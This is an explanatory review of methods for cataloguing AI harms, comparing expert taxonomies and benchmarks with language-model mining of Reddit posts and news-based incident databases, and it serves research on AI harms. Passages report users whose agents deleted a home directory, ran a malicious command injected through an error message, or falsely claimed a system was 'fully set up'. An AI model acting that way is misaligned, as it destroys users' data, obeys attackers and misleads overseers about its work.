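# Mining online communities to discover what a society considers harmful from AI

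## What a list of AI harms is for and who usually writes it

Mining online communities for AI harms means collecting what people have already written about AI in forums, complaints and reviews, then using software, now mostly language models, to sort it into kinds of harm. Researchers use it to find out what a society considers harmful without first asking a panel of experts. One harm found this way is the grief people feel when a company withdraws or alters an AI companion, a chatbot they had come to treat as a friend or partner. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study of 5.7 million Reddit posts, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert list they reviewed.

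A list of AI harms is usually a taxonomy, a set of harm categories in which broad ones are divided into narrower ones. A harm category is a named and defined type of harm, such as "leak of personal data", under which people can file individual cases. Companies build so much on these lists that a missing category matters in practice.

### One category, from definition to refusal

Privacy is one of twelve categories in AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks for the AI industry. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the written policy. A chatbot may share publicly available information about a person, but not sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, a password or a bank-account number.

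Suppliers then turned that definition into a test set by writing prompts that try to get a chatbot to break the rule. They wrote 1,000 for a practice set that developers can request and 1,000 for an official set that MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can train a chatbot to pass it. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, while others imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Several language models together judge whether each answer violates the policy.

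A filter does nearly the same job in a live product. Developers train a "guard model" to judge whether a message breaks a policy, then put it between the chatbot and the user. MLCommons does not disclose which models make up its jury, because a developer could use them to filter an unsafe chatbot's responses and get a perfect score. The definition also guides training. Developers show a model many requests for private information, each paired with a refusal, and the people who write those pairs need to know which requests the model should refuse. Auditors also work from lists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, 2026) offers a shared, open set of concepts for audits and leaves practitioners to calibrate the method.

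A harm without a category gets no test prompts, no filter and no training examples. Grief over a lost AI companion would be hard to include in a benchmark even if the team wanted to, because benchmarks like AILuminate score single answers to single prompts, and this grief comes from the company's decision to retire the model.

### How experts build a taxonomy

Most taxonomies in use are top-down, meaning experts write the categories before looking at cases. A bottom-up taxonomy derives its categories from what people report. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that merges dozens of published taxonomies, shows how thorough the expert approach can be.

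For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 17,288 records from research databases, citations and expert suggestions, and screened 7,945 of them. Machine-learning software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped screening once they no longer found anything useful. That left 43 documents, and later recommendations brought the total to 74. The team copied 1,725 risks from these, trying to keep the original wording.

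The team then sorted the risks, a step that the project's longer preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), explains in more detail. They started with an existing taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six areas, and tried to file every risk under it. Some did not fit, most often those involving failures of the AI systems themselves, security holes, and races between developers or weak governance. The team looked for themes among these leftovers, changed the categories to fit them, and repeated the process until the scheme could hold nearly everything. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

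| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
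| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from many AIs interacting |

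The category closest to the case of the user grieving an AI companion is "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI. This definition treats the user's attachment as the problem and doesn't cover the loss of the companion.

Merging expert lists helps because the average source document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so almost any single list has large gaps that the others can fill. Slattery and colleagues call their method partly bottom-up, since they revised their categories to accommodate risks that didn't fit the existing ones. But those risks also came from experts' lists. Although a few of these lists start from cases (one recent addition sorts 499 publicly reported incidents), for the most part the repository can only contain what some expert had already thought to write down.

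### What experts see and what they miss

Forums are a poor source of information about harms that have not happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic. They also miss harms that few people could trace to a chatbot they used, such as a slow shift of power towards a handful of companies. When Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit-based taxonomy with the 24 MIT subdomains, it fully covered 13, partly covered 8, and omitted power centralization, environmental harm and AI welfare. Reddit users did discuss those three subjects, but too rarely for them to get their own categories. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing.

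The subjects missing from the Reddit taxonomy are close to the ones that worry experts most. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's answers in between. The panel expected the most severe harms over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. The Reddit taxonomy fully covers only the last of these. The panel also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, at 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody adds new safeguards. People who work on AI risk may lean towards high numbers. The case for consulting experts holds even if their estimates are too high, because there are some severe harms that people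 don't post about until it is too late to prevent them.

Relying on experts alone has its own drawbacks, and the most obvious is that it is slow. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions, from August 2024, December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025. That is fast for an expert list, but each version can only add frameworks that someone has already written, published and brought to the team's attention. The December 2025 update added a British government paper from 2023. AILuminate has gained French and Chinese versions since its English-only release, but MLCommons still describes twelve categories. Rowe and colleagues, by contrast, could see the effect of a product change in Reddit posts within days.

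Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version of the preprint by Slattery and colleagues, 46 had a corresponding author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. Fifty came from universities or industry, and the most common affiliation was Google DeepMind. The search covered only English-language documents. AILuminate's working group was open to anyone but consisted mainly of researchers and engineers. These lists may still be right, but few of their authors are likely to drive for a delivery app whose software sets their pay. Unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms is another harm that Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit but not in the MIT taxonomy.

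A subtler complaint is that the same category can mean different things in different places. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, borrow the term "vernacularization" from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities take up human rights. In vernacularization, a community reworks a principle to suit its own norms, whereas in translation, specialists bring a finished definition to a new setting and the locals receive it.

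Kennedy and Vargas Campos use schools as their worked example. A general taxonomy defines misinformation as false or misleading content that gives people false beliefs. For schools, they rename the category "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and extend it to material that looks right but rests on reasoning the field has rejected. The damage is also different in schools, where a pupil who learns from bad material falls behind, the bond between pupil and teacher suffers, and the teacher may be blamed for what the software did. Expectations of privacy differ too. Schools accept more monitoring by teachers, and more sharing of sensitive information with parents, than most adults would tolerate elsewhere, but pupils also need room to make mistakes safely. A rule that treats every locale alike, as AILuminate's does, cannot reflect these differences.

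The diagnosis is arguably more convincing than the demonstration, because the two researchers derived the school's norms from educational theory and no school community did the reworking. The example illustrates what a local taxonomy could look like, but it doesn't show that one would emerge. Kennedy and Vargas Campos also concede that the process takes time and money, and that communities with bad memories of past research may refuse to take part. Forum mining is cheaper, doesn't require an invitation, and picks up people's own words. But it doesn't let the community decide what those words should mean. Letting the community decide is also the idea behind filters that a community defines for itself.

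### Harm, risk and opinion

Writers on AI use "risk" and "harm" loosely. Only eight of the 65 documents in the preprint defined risk. Ghosh and colleagues follow the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Rowe and colleagues define harm as a setback that has actually happened to someone's interests, autonomy or lived experience. For example, if a model has memorised people's home addresses, those addresses are a hazard. The risk depends on how likely the model is to reveal one and how bad that would be. Harm occurs if a stalker uses a revealed address to find someone.

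The line between actual and possible harm is not always clear. Someone may lie awake for weeks worrying that private chats will leak, and Rowe and colleagues count such serious anxiety as a harm in itself, even if the leak never happens. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, handles this difficulty by recording separately whether a harm occurred or only may occur. It also separates tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot. Data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse, which gives anyone building a dataset a reason to favour injuries and lost money over grief.

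What people consider harmful can also differ from what is harmful. Mining can measure what people consider harmful, within limits, because a post is evidence of what its author thinks or feels. Whether the author is right depends on facts the post may not contain, such as whether a chatbot caused a breakdown or was only in use at the time, and on a moral view about which setbacks count as harms. People may fear something harmless, and they may also miss a real harm, as when a job applicant rejected by biased software never learns of the bias. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat posts as "noisy traces" of harm.

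Expert tests have this problem too. Under AILuminate's guidance, human annotators, who label answers by hand, must apply the written policy whatever their personal views. Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy was not made for assessing the risk of actual harm. A good grade means that a chatbot mostly followed the rules, and whether those rules track harm depends on the people who wrote them.

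### Discovery, ranking and decision

Much confusion about these methods comes from treating three tasks as one: discovering that a harm exists, ranking it against other harms by how common or serious it is, and deciding what an AI system, or the company behind it, should do about it.

The MIT repository is only for discovery; Slattery and colleagues say that it does not capture likelihood or severity. The expert panel did ranking. AILuminate's policy is a set of decisions about which answers are acceptable. A few dozen credible posts from the grieving users might be enough for discovery. Ranking would require knowing how many companion users grieve, including those who never post, and how badly. Even a perfect ranking would not settle whether the company should keep the old model running, give more warning, or discourage such attachments. Because a method that is excellent for one of these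 jobs can be useless for another, it makes sense to ask which jobs each method can do.

Discovery at scale also depends on whether the software sorts posts correctly. To check theirs, two of the Reddit researchers reviewed 50 posts that the software had flagged as describing an AI harm and 50 that it had not. The results they report imply that 35 of the flagged posts did describe an AI harm, as did one of the unflagged posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly, is therefore 35/50, or 0.70. Recall, the share of posts describing an AI harm that the software flagged, is 35/36, or 0.97.

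That recall figure overstates the software's performance because the sample held equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts. In the full collection, the software flagged about 575,000 posts and left about 5.1 million unflagged. If one in 50 of the unflagged posts is a missed report, as in the sample, the software missed roughly 100,000 reports and caught about 400,000, which lowers recall to around 0.80. This estimate rests on a single missed report in the sample, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

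Both measures also depend on the human verdicts being sound. Before discussing their differences, the two researchers gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 posts. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be, or (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here chance agreement is about 0.54, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78. That is respectable, but two annotators with the same blind spot would agree even where both are wrong. On the expert side, Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested even whether people outside their team would file new risks under the same subdomains.

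## From forum posts to a list of harms

Rowe and colleagues at Google derived 12 broad harm categories, divided into 47 narrower ones, from 5.7 million Reddit posts. A small, cheap language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, read the posts and drew up the categories in five stages. People wrote its instructions and checked samples of its output.

| Stage | What the model did | What people checked | Result | Cost |
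|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Flagged 575,000 posts as describing an AI harm | 100 posts, half of them flagged | Precision 0.70, recall 0.97 | $2,632 |
| Coding | Answered six set questions about each flagged post | 94 posts | 81–100% of answers right on five questions, 67% on the other | $464 |
| Summarising | Wrote two or three sentences on each post | 100 summaries | 93% factual, 96% complete | $184 |
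| Building categories | Extracted concepts from the summaries, merged them and arranged them in a hierarchy | Coverage of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository | 13 covered, 8 partly, 3 not | $39 for extracting concepts |
| Assigning posts | Filed each post under one or more categories | 129 labels on 60 posts | 89% of labels right | $195 with merging and arranging, over two runs |

Running the model cost $3,515 in total. Three-quarters of that went on filtering, because the model had to process ten posts for every one it kept. The figure excludes salaries, but a university group or a charity could afford to repeat the analysis every few months if it could get the posts.

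### Choosing where to look

The team began with 90 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based communities) where they knew people discussed AI harms, ranging from r/replika, for users of a companion app, to r/legaladvice. They labelled 124 posts from these by hand and used them to write an instruction telling the model what counts as an AI harm. To handle edge cases, the instruction specifies that complaints about "bots" count only if the post refers to something AI does, and that a hypothetical harm counts only if the post's author is clearly anxious or distressed about it.

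Next they ran the instruction on a sample of posts from every active subreddit in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 communities with the highest share of harm posts. After labelling another 310 posts and tightening the instruction again, they applied it to the 5.7 million posts from these communities between January 2025 and June 2026.

These choices limit what the study could find. Ranking communities by their share of harm posts favours forums devoted to AI over big general ones, where parents or patients might only rarely mention a chatbot. The team also dropped posts under 50 words. It left out all comments, where other users confirm or dispute complaints, because its copy of Reddit held only some of them.

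The choice of months can affect the trends. The list would include a forum that started in spring 2026 but miss one that was full of complaints about AI in early 2025 and had gone quiet by May 2026. This could explain some of the growth that Rowe and colleagues report over the 18 months, though probably not the sudden jumps within a week or two.

### False alarms and missed reports

The researchers made the filter lenient on purpose because a rejected report is lost for good, whereas they expected the later stages to remove false alarms. With a precision of 0.70, about 30% of the flagged posts, or roughly 172,000, are false alarms.

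Most of the false alarms seem to have stayed in the harm counts. The final counts include only 21,629 posts under "Other", so unless many posts got no label, some 150,000 false alarms ended up in a harm category. Many are probably in the largest one, user frustration, where Rowe and colleagues say that many posts are routine complaints about usability.

The number of missed reports is harder to estimate, because the reweighted recall of around 0.80 is based on a single miss among 50 unflagged posts. The 95% confidence interval for one in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Across 5.2 million unflagged posts, that is between 3,000 and 550,000 missed reports, which puts recall between 0.42 and 0.99.

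A bigger sample would have made the recall estimate much more precise. If the team had checked 1,000 unflagged posts and found 20 misses, the same calculation would put recall between about 0.72 and 0.86. That precision matters a great deal to anyone who wants to quote the counts, but hardly at all for discovering harms.

### Coding and summarising

The model then answered six questions about each flagged post: who suffered the harm, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how severe the author seemed to think the harm was, what kind of data it involved, and which AI capability caused it. In three rounds, the team tried the questions on 200 posts and revised them. Many posts are vague about who was using the AI, so the model did worst on that question, and people disagreed on it too. The model got severity right every time, but the researchers checked only eight posts for that question.

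The two researchers agreed on whether the summaries were complete 93% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.19. Kappa is low here because nearly every summary passed. Two people who each approve 95 or 96% of summaries will agree about 91% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or 0.19. Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for such lopsided data, is 0.92. The summaries are mostly good, but the check provides little evidence about whether two people could agree on which ones are bad.

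A bigger weakness is that the researchers judged answers the model had already given, and people tend to accept a plausible label when they see one. This kind of check also can't show how often the model left out a label it should have added.

### Turning summaries into categories

The traditional way to build a taxonomy from many texts is clustering. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups texts with similar numbers. This works at any scale, but it labels each group with only a few typical words, so a person still has to decide what the group is about and where it ends. A language model can write names and definitions directly, but it can read only a limited amount of text at once. Earlier systems that used language models therefore gave them only a sample and risked missing whatever it left out.

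Rowe and colleagues wanted to name and define the harms without sampling. The model first reduced each summary to short concepts, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement", averaging 4.89 per post. It then merged duplicates and different wordings of the same idea in batches of 200, repeating this until 43,000 concepts remained. The team ranked these by number of posts and gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt, asking for a two-level hierarchy. Each definition had to state what triggers the harm, what it does to the user, and where the neighbouring category begins.

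The researchers report 1.6 million concepts from all 575,000 posts, but at 4.89 concepts per post the total should be 2.8 million. Their cost breakdown lists a separate run on 12 months of data, with 326,745 posts, which at the same rate would give almost exactly 1.6 million. The total probably comes from that run. The 43,000 merged concepts may too, in which case it is unclear how many concepts the final taxonomy started from.

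The researchers describe the taxonomy as built entirely from the bottom up. The last prompt included no existing list of harms, but expert categories could have influenced earlier steps. The six coding questions drew partly on two databases of AI incidents. The model's answers to those questions were part of its input when it wrote the summaries, and it took the concepts from the summaries. Its training data presumably also included many AI risk reports. The category "Supply Chain and Third-Party Integration Vulnerabilities" sounds more like a security consultant's wording than a Reddit user's. Having other models, or people, build categories from the same posts would show which ones recur. Rowe and colleagues suggest comparing models in this way but have not yet done it.

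In the last stage, the model reread each post in full and assigned it to every category that described a core part of the post, if the model was at least 70% certain. The check covered 129 labels across 59 possible categories, an average of about two per category. That is enough to show that the model does well overall, but far too few to show how well it does on any single category.

### What the Reddit users reported

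Because a post can fall under several categories, the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Broad category (shortened) | Posts | Share | Largest narrower category |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and errors | 94,005 | 16% | Ignoring instructions |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
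| Platform governance | 77,704 | 14% | Wrongly blocked content |
| Privacy | 73,815 | 13% | Leaks of personal data |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Algorithmic management of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% | Job losses |
| Agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Smart-device malfunctions |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
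| Intellectual property | 9,157 | 2% | Copying artists' styles |

These counts are a poor guide to how important each harm is. The model put 99,458 posts under minor annoyances and 5,393 under severe mental health crises and self-harm. Reddit's users also don't resemble the general population.

How a broad category breaks down is often more useful to know than how large it is. Under privacy, for example, the taxonomy separates leaks of personal data, leaks of company secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance. Each needs a different remedy. One user had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot, deleted the account, and was still terrified that the chats would leak. Better rules on data retention might help that person but would not help the employee who quit after one day because the employer used AI to monitor calls.

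Complaints about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026 as products such as OpenClaw spread. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another user's coding assistant hit an error during an installation and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which let a hacker into the computer. A third user's agent reported that a system was "fully set up", and the user discovered only through testing that it had never existed. Expert lists already include agents that malfunction or are hijacked by attackers, but the posts also show that users often cannot tell what an agent has done. Rowe and colleagues therefore recommend action logs, confirmation steps and a way to undo actions.

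The category for grief over lost AI companions contains 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total, and over half of them come from three subreddits. Weekly counts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises coincided with changes at Character.AI, a companion app, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the following spring.

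The timing leaves little doubt about what prompted these posts, but users described different losses. Some used the language of bereavement, while another user didn't want an "AI friend" and just missed the old model's tone. Whether a company owes people a farewell period or only a setting for tone depends on how many of the 8,477 belong to each group, which can't be determined from the count.

Other harms grew without any spike. Posts about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily larger share over the 18 months. Many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI tools and left them to sort out the results.

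Two researchers judged from names and descriptions whether the Reddit categories covered each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy. They agreed on 21 before discussion, but some of the matches are generous. They marked the toxic content subdomain as fully covered by categories on mental health crises, deepfakes, misleading media and recommender systems, although the Reddit taxonomy has no category for toxic content. The partial match for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers, is based on a category about vendors' hype. A stricter reader would find fewer than 13 full matches.

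### How rare harms drop out

New harms are often rare at first, so ranking concepts by frequency makes them harder to discover. Keeping only the 20,000 most common removed more than half of the 43,000 merged concepts before the model built any categories. The 47 narrower categories hold an average of over 400 of the remaining concepts each, so an unusual concept has to stand out to get its own category. The smallest final category, on plagiarism, holds 1,324 posts. A harm that 300 people described clearly could therefore be in the data but missing from the taxonomy.

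Grief over AI companions could also have ended up without its own category. It got one because GPT-4o had an enormous number of users. If the only such event had been the closure of an app with 2,000 devoted users, the model would probably have classified their posts under dependency or disruptive software updates.

Some evidence suggests that language models make this worse by lumping things together. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model sorted codes, the short labels analysts attach to passages of text, into fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), on research into how people interact with robots, reports only partial agreement between a model and human analysts, with less agreement on abstract or socially situated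 themes. The model sometimes did worse on subthemes, which are roughly as specific as the 47 Reddit categories, than on broad themes. That experiment used a single model, so others may behave differently.

Models do better at labelling individual passages. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each code preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 comparisons, although they found more depth in the human ones. None of these results is enough on its own, but together they suggest that a model is better at naming what a post is about than at deciding which posts belong together.

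Keeping rare harms on the list would take little work. The Google team had already coded how severe each author thought the harm was, and could have ranked concepts by severity or growth as well as frequency. The team could also have read a few hundred of the 23,000 concepts that fell below the cutoff.

### Starting from fixed categories

Another design fixes the broad categories first and asks the model only to fill them. *QuaLLM* (Nagaraj Rao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) did this with two subreddits for Uber and Lyft drivers, covering 65,377 posts and 1.39 million comments from 2019 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the discussions in groups of five and listed the drivers' concerns about AI and the platforms' algorithms. It had to attach a quotation to each concern, which the researchers found helped stop it from making things up. The model then sorted the 58,728 concerns into four themes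 or "Other", picked the top five concerns in each theme, and counted how many of the rest fitted under them.

Transparency accounted for 42% of concerns, mostly about opaque fares, incentives and surge pricing. Predictability and workers' control over their work accounted for 22%, safety and time for 10.5%, and fairness for 7%. The remaining 18.5% fell under "Other".

Some of the theme names are a problem because they describe remedies instead of harms. The full name of the largest theme is "Enhancing Transparency and Explainability". A driver who complains that nobody can explain a fare may want an explanation, or may want to be paid more. Filing the complaint under transparency partly decides the remedy while the researchers are still supposed to be discovering harms.

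In a companion study, *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine drivers and had them mark up screenshots of the apps with the information they were missing. The drivers wanted to know more about promotions, fares, routes and how the app allocates rides, and the researchers propose that regulators make platforms publish regular transparency reports. The forum data agreed with the interviews, but the researchers were looking for transparency problems in both, so the agreement can't show that transparency is what drivers care about most.

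QuaLLM has the same trouble with false alarms as the Google study. Two researchers listed the concerns in 125 posts and their comments and compared their list with the model's. The model had found 78% of the concerns on their list, but only 55% of the concerns it reported were on it. Most of the extra concerns were real but had nothing to do with algorithms, and Nagaraj Rao and colleagues were not very worried because these would end up in the "Other" category. But if 45% of all 58,728 concerns were off topic, that is about 26,400, and "Other" holds fewer than 11,000. Roughly a third of the concerns they went on to analyse would then be ones the researchers would have left out.

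In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) took their categories from the US standards agency NIST, whose risk framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots from 51 subreddits, up to June 2025. GPT-4.1 mini assigned each reported problem to a chatbot and a NIST category. "Valid and reliable", which covers wrong answers and poor performance, accounted for 58% of the reports. "Accountable and transparent" accounted for 16%, "secure and resilient" 9%, "safe" 6%, "fair" 5%, privacy 4% and explainability 1%.

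Fixed categories let researchers compare products. For each chatbot and category, Li and colleagues calculated how many reports there would be if all seven chatbots had the same mix of problems, then measured how far the actual number differed from that as a standardised residual. A residual beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. ChatGPT had more reports than expected in the "safe" category (+9.7), Gemini in privacy (+3.7) and Claude in "secure and resilient" (+7.8). The researchers call a chatbot's pattern of residuals its "risk fingerprint".

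The fingerprints are real patterns in the posts, but they are easy to misread. The complaints behind Claude's score were largely about outages and disruption, although the score seems to indicate a security problem. The profiles may also reflect who uses each chatbot, and for what, as much as the chatbots themselves. Because Reddit's interface returned only top-ranking posts, the sample favours complaints that other users had already voted up. Li and colleagues describe the results as directional and not causal.

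Fixed categories also make the model's labels easier to check. The team coded 200 entries by hand, and the model's NIST category matched theirs 87% of the time. This is a stricter test than asking people whether a label they can already see looks right, and it is hard to run on a taxonomy that the model generates as it goes along.

The drawback is that old categories can hide new harms. Li and colleagues quote a user who compared a model update to watching a friend "being slowly lobotomized". They described this as a sense of grief but classified it under "safe", as emotional overreliance. So they had already recorded the harm that the Google team later presented as a discovery, but as a problem with the user's attachment. They put another user's complaint that the Gemini app had no icon under "accountable and transparent".

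Li and colleagues recovered some of the detail by having the model write a free-text description of each problem, then clustering the 25,938 different descriptions that resulted. Two researchers named the clusters. The clustering method assigns every description to the nearest cluster, however poor the fit, so unusual ones don't stand out here either.

I expect fixed categories to work better for tracking known harms over time or across products, because the numbers stay comparable from month to month. For discovering new harms, the most interesting material is whatever doesn't fit the categories, and a study with fixed categories can still keep that material and read it. QuaLLM's "Other" category held over 10,000 concerns, which the researchers excluded from further analysis.

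### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Labelling errors that depend on who is speaking are more dangerous than random errors, which make a large study's results less precise but don't necessarily bias them. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) looked for speaker-dependent errors in 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The study compared three language models with small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes.

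The small classifiers performed best, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT and under 0.30 for two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The language models also identified rare themes far too often, and overcounted some more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

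Errors also varied with the speaker's circumstances, such as being a refugee or a host. The small classifiers showed this bias on one of 19 themes, while the language models showed it on many. On one theme, low educational ambitions, the sociologists' codes showed a clear difference between refugees and hosts that ChatGPT's labels did not reproduce. A study of AI harms with the same flaw could undercount harms to people who write in a dialect or a second language, and an overall accuracy figure would not reveal it.

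Those models are old, and Reddit English is much closer to what language models learn from than translated interviews with refugees are, so the bias in the Google study is probably smaller. But better models don't remove the problem. Ashwin and colleagues added Llama 3 in the journal version and came to the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which measures how often a model's labels lead researchers to wrong statistical conclusions, finds that the risk persists with larger models and even when the labels are accurate. On average, 1,000 human labels gave more trustworthy conclusions than any approach that relied on model labels.

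Categories for rare harms are especially vulnerable to mislabeling, because a small error rate applies to a huge number of posts. Suppose that 1,000 of 575,000 posts describe some harm, and that the model finds all of them but wrongly applies the label to 1% of the rest. That adds 5,740 false cases, so only about 15% of the posts in the category belong there. The Google team checked about two labels per category, which is too few to detect this problem, but reading 50 posts from each of the smaller categories would reveal it.

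### Using posts without asking

None of the people whose posts went into these studies agreed to take part. Rowe and colleagues and Li and colleagues both rely on the common view among university ethics boards that research on public, pseudonymous posts needs no review. The Google team concede that posting publicly is not the same as consenting. They paraphrased every quotation so nobody can find its author with a search engine, and they plan to release the model's summaries but not the original posts. They also used a service that doesn't train on the data it processes.

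These precautions are sensible, and the case for going ahead is strong when the complaints would otherwise go unheard. It is awkward, though, that 8,091 of the posts fall into the taxonomy's category for training AI on people's data without their consent. One poster was "completely horrified" to learn that a platform had been passing on users' posts and comments for this purpose. Such a person may not see much difference between training a model on their post and having a model at Google summarise it for publication.

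Paraphrasing also protects people only from strangers, since a friend or employer could still recognise an unusual story. Of the posts, 5,393 concern severe mental health crises. The Reddit crawl the team used keeps track of deleted posts, but a public dataset can't do this once other people have downloaded it.

Access to the posts is uneven as well. The Google researchers had an existing crawl from an organisation some of them belong to. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues used a public archive and had to stop at 2022, because Reddit restricted its data interface in 2023. Running the model may cost only a few thousand dollars, but for now the companies that people are complaining about are among the groups best placed to mine complaints about AI.

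## Harm categories drawn from news reports

News reports are the other large source researchers use to build lists of AI harms. A news story usually names the product and the people involved, and an editor has normally asked some questions before printing it. But a story also has to interest a newsroom, so these lists tend to leave out harms that would make dull stories.

### From story to database entry

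When a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, as one reportedly did in Austin in March 2026, anyone can submit the article to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public archive of harms involving AI. An editor then considers five questions from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): whether a specific event took place, whether an AI system was involved, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, whether someone suffered harm or came close to it, and whether the evidence is good enough. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

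The editor also checks whether the database already covers the event. If it doesn't, the editor writes a new entry with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the system, its developer, whoever deployed it and the people it harmed. Titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. If a regulator investigates the blocked ambulance months later, or the patient's family sues, editors add the resulting documents to the same entry.

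The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor would process the same article without an editor, following the steps described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents (harm has happened), hazards (harm could plausibly happen) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. To catch duplicates, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another language model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

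This works less well for long-running stories. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to form a separate event. The regulator's notice about the ambulance could therefore become a second incident.

A third archive is the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Like the AI Incident Database, it relies on people, but it draws more on court records and research reports.

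| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Human editors, helped by public submissions | Language models | People, who submit and review entries by hand |
| What counts | A specific event in which AI helped cause alleged harm or a near miss | An event with actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis; also broader "issues" |
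| Duplicates | Editors add later reports to the existing entry | Software compares summaries and a model decides; late articles may become new entries | One entry can cover many reports, about seven on average |
| Size | Entry numbers had reached 1,828 by November 2026 | About 17,000 in September 2026 | More than 1,500 in 2024 |

The AI Incident Database has more than doubled since 2024, when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported just over 750 incidents. The OECD total is about nine times larger, but it includes hazards, such as a story about the funding of AI-enabled weapons, and probably some duplicates. The models also sometimes apply the label "incident" too loosely, as they did with an account of job losses even though their own output described the information as "unverified and anonymous".

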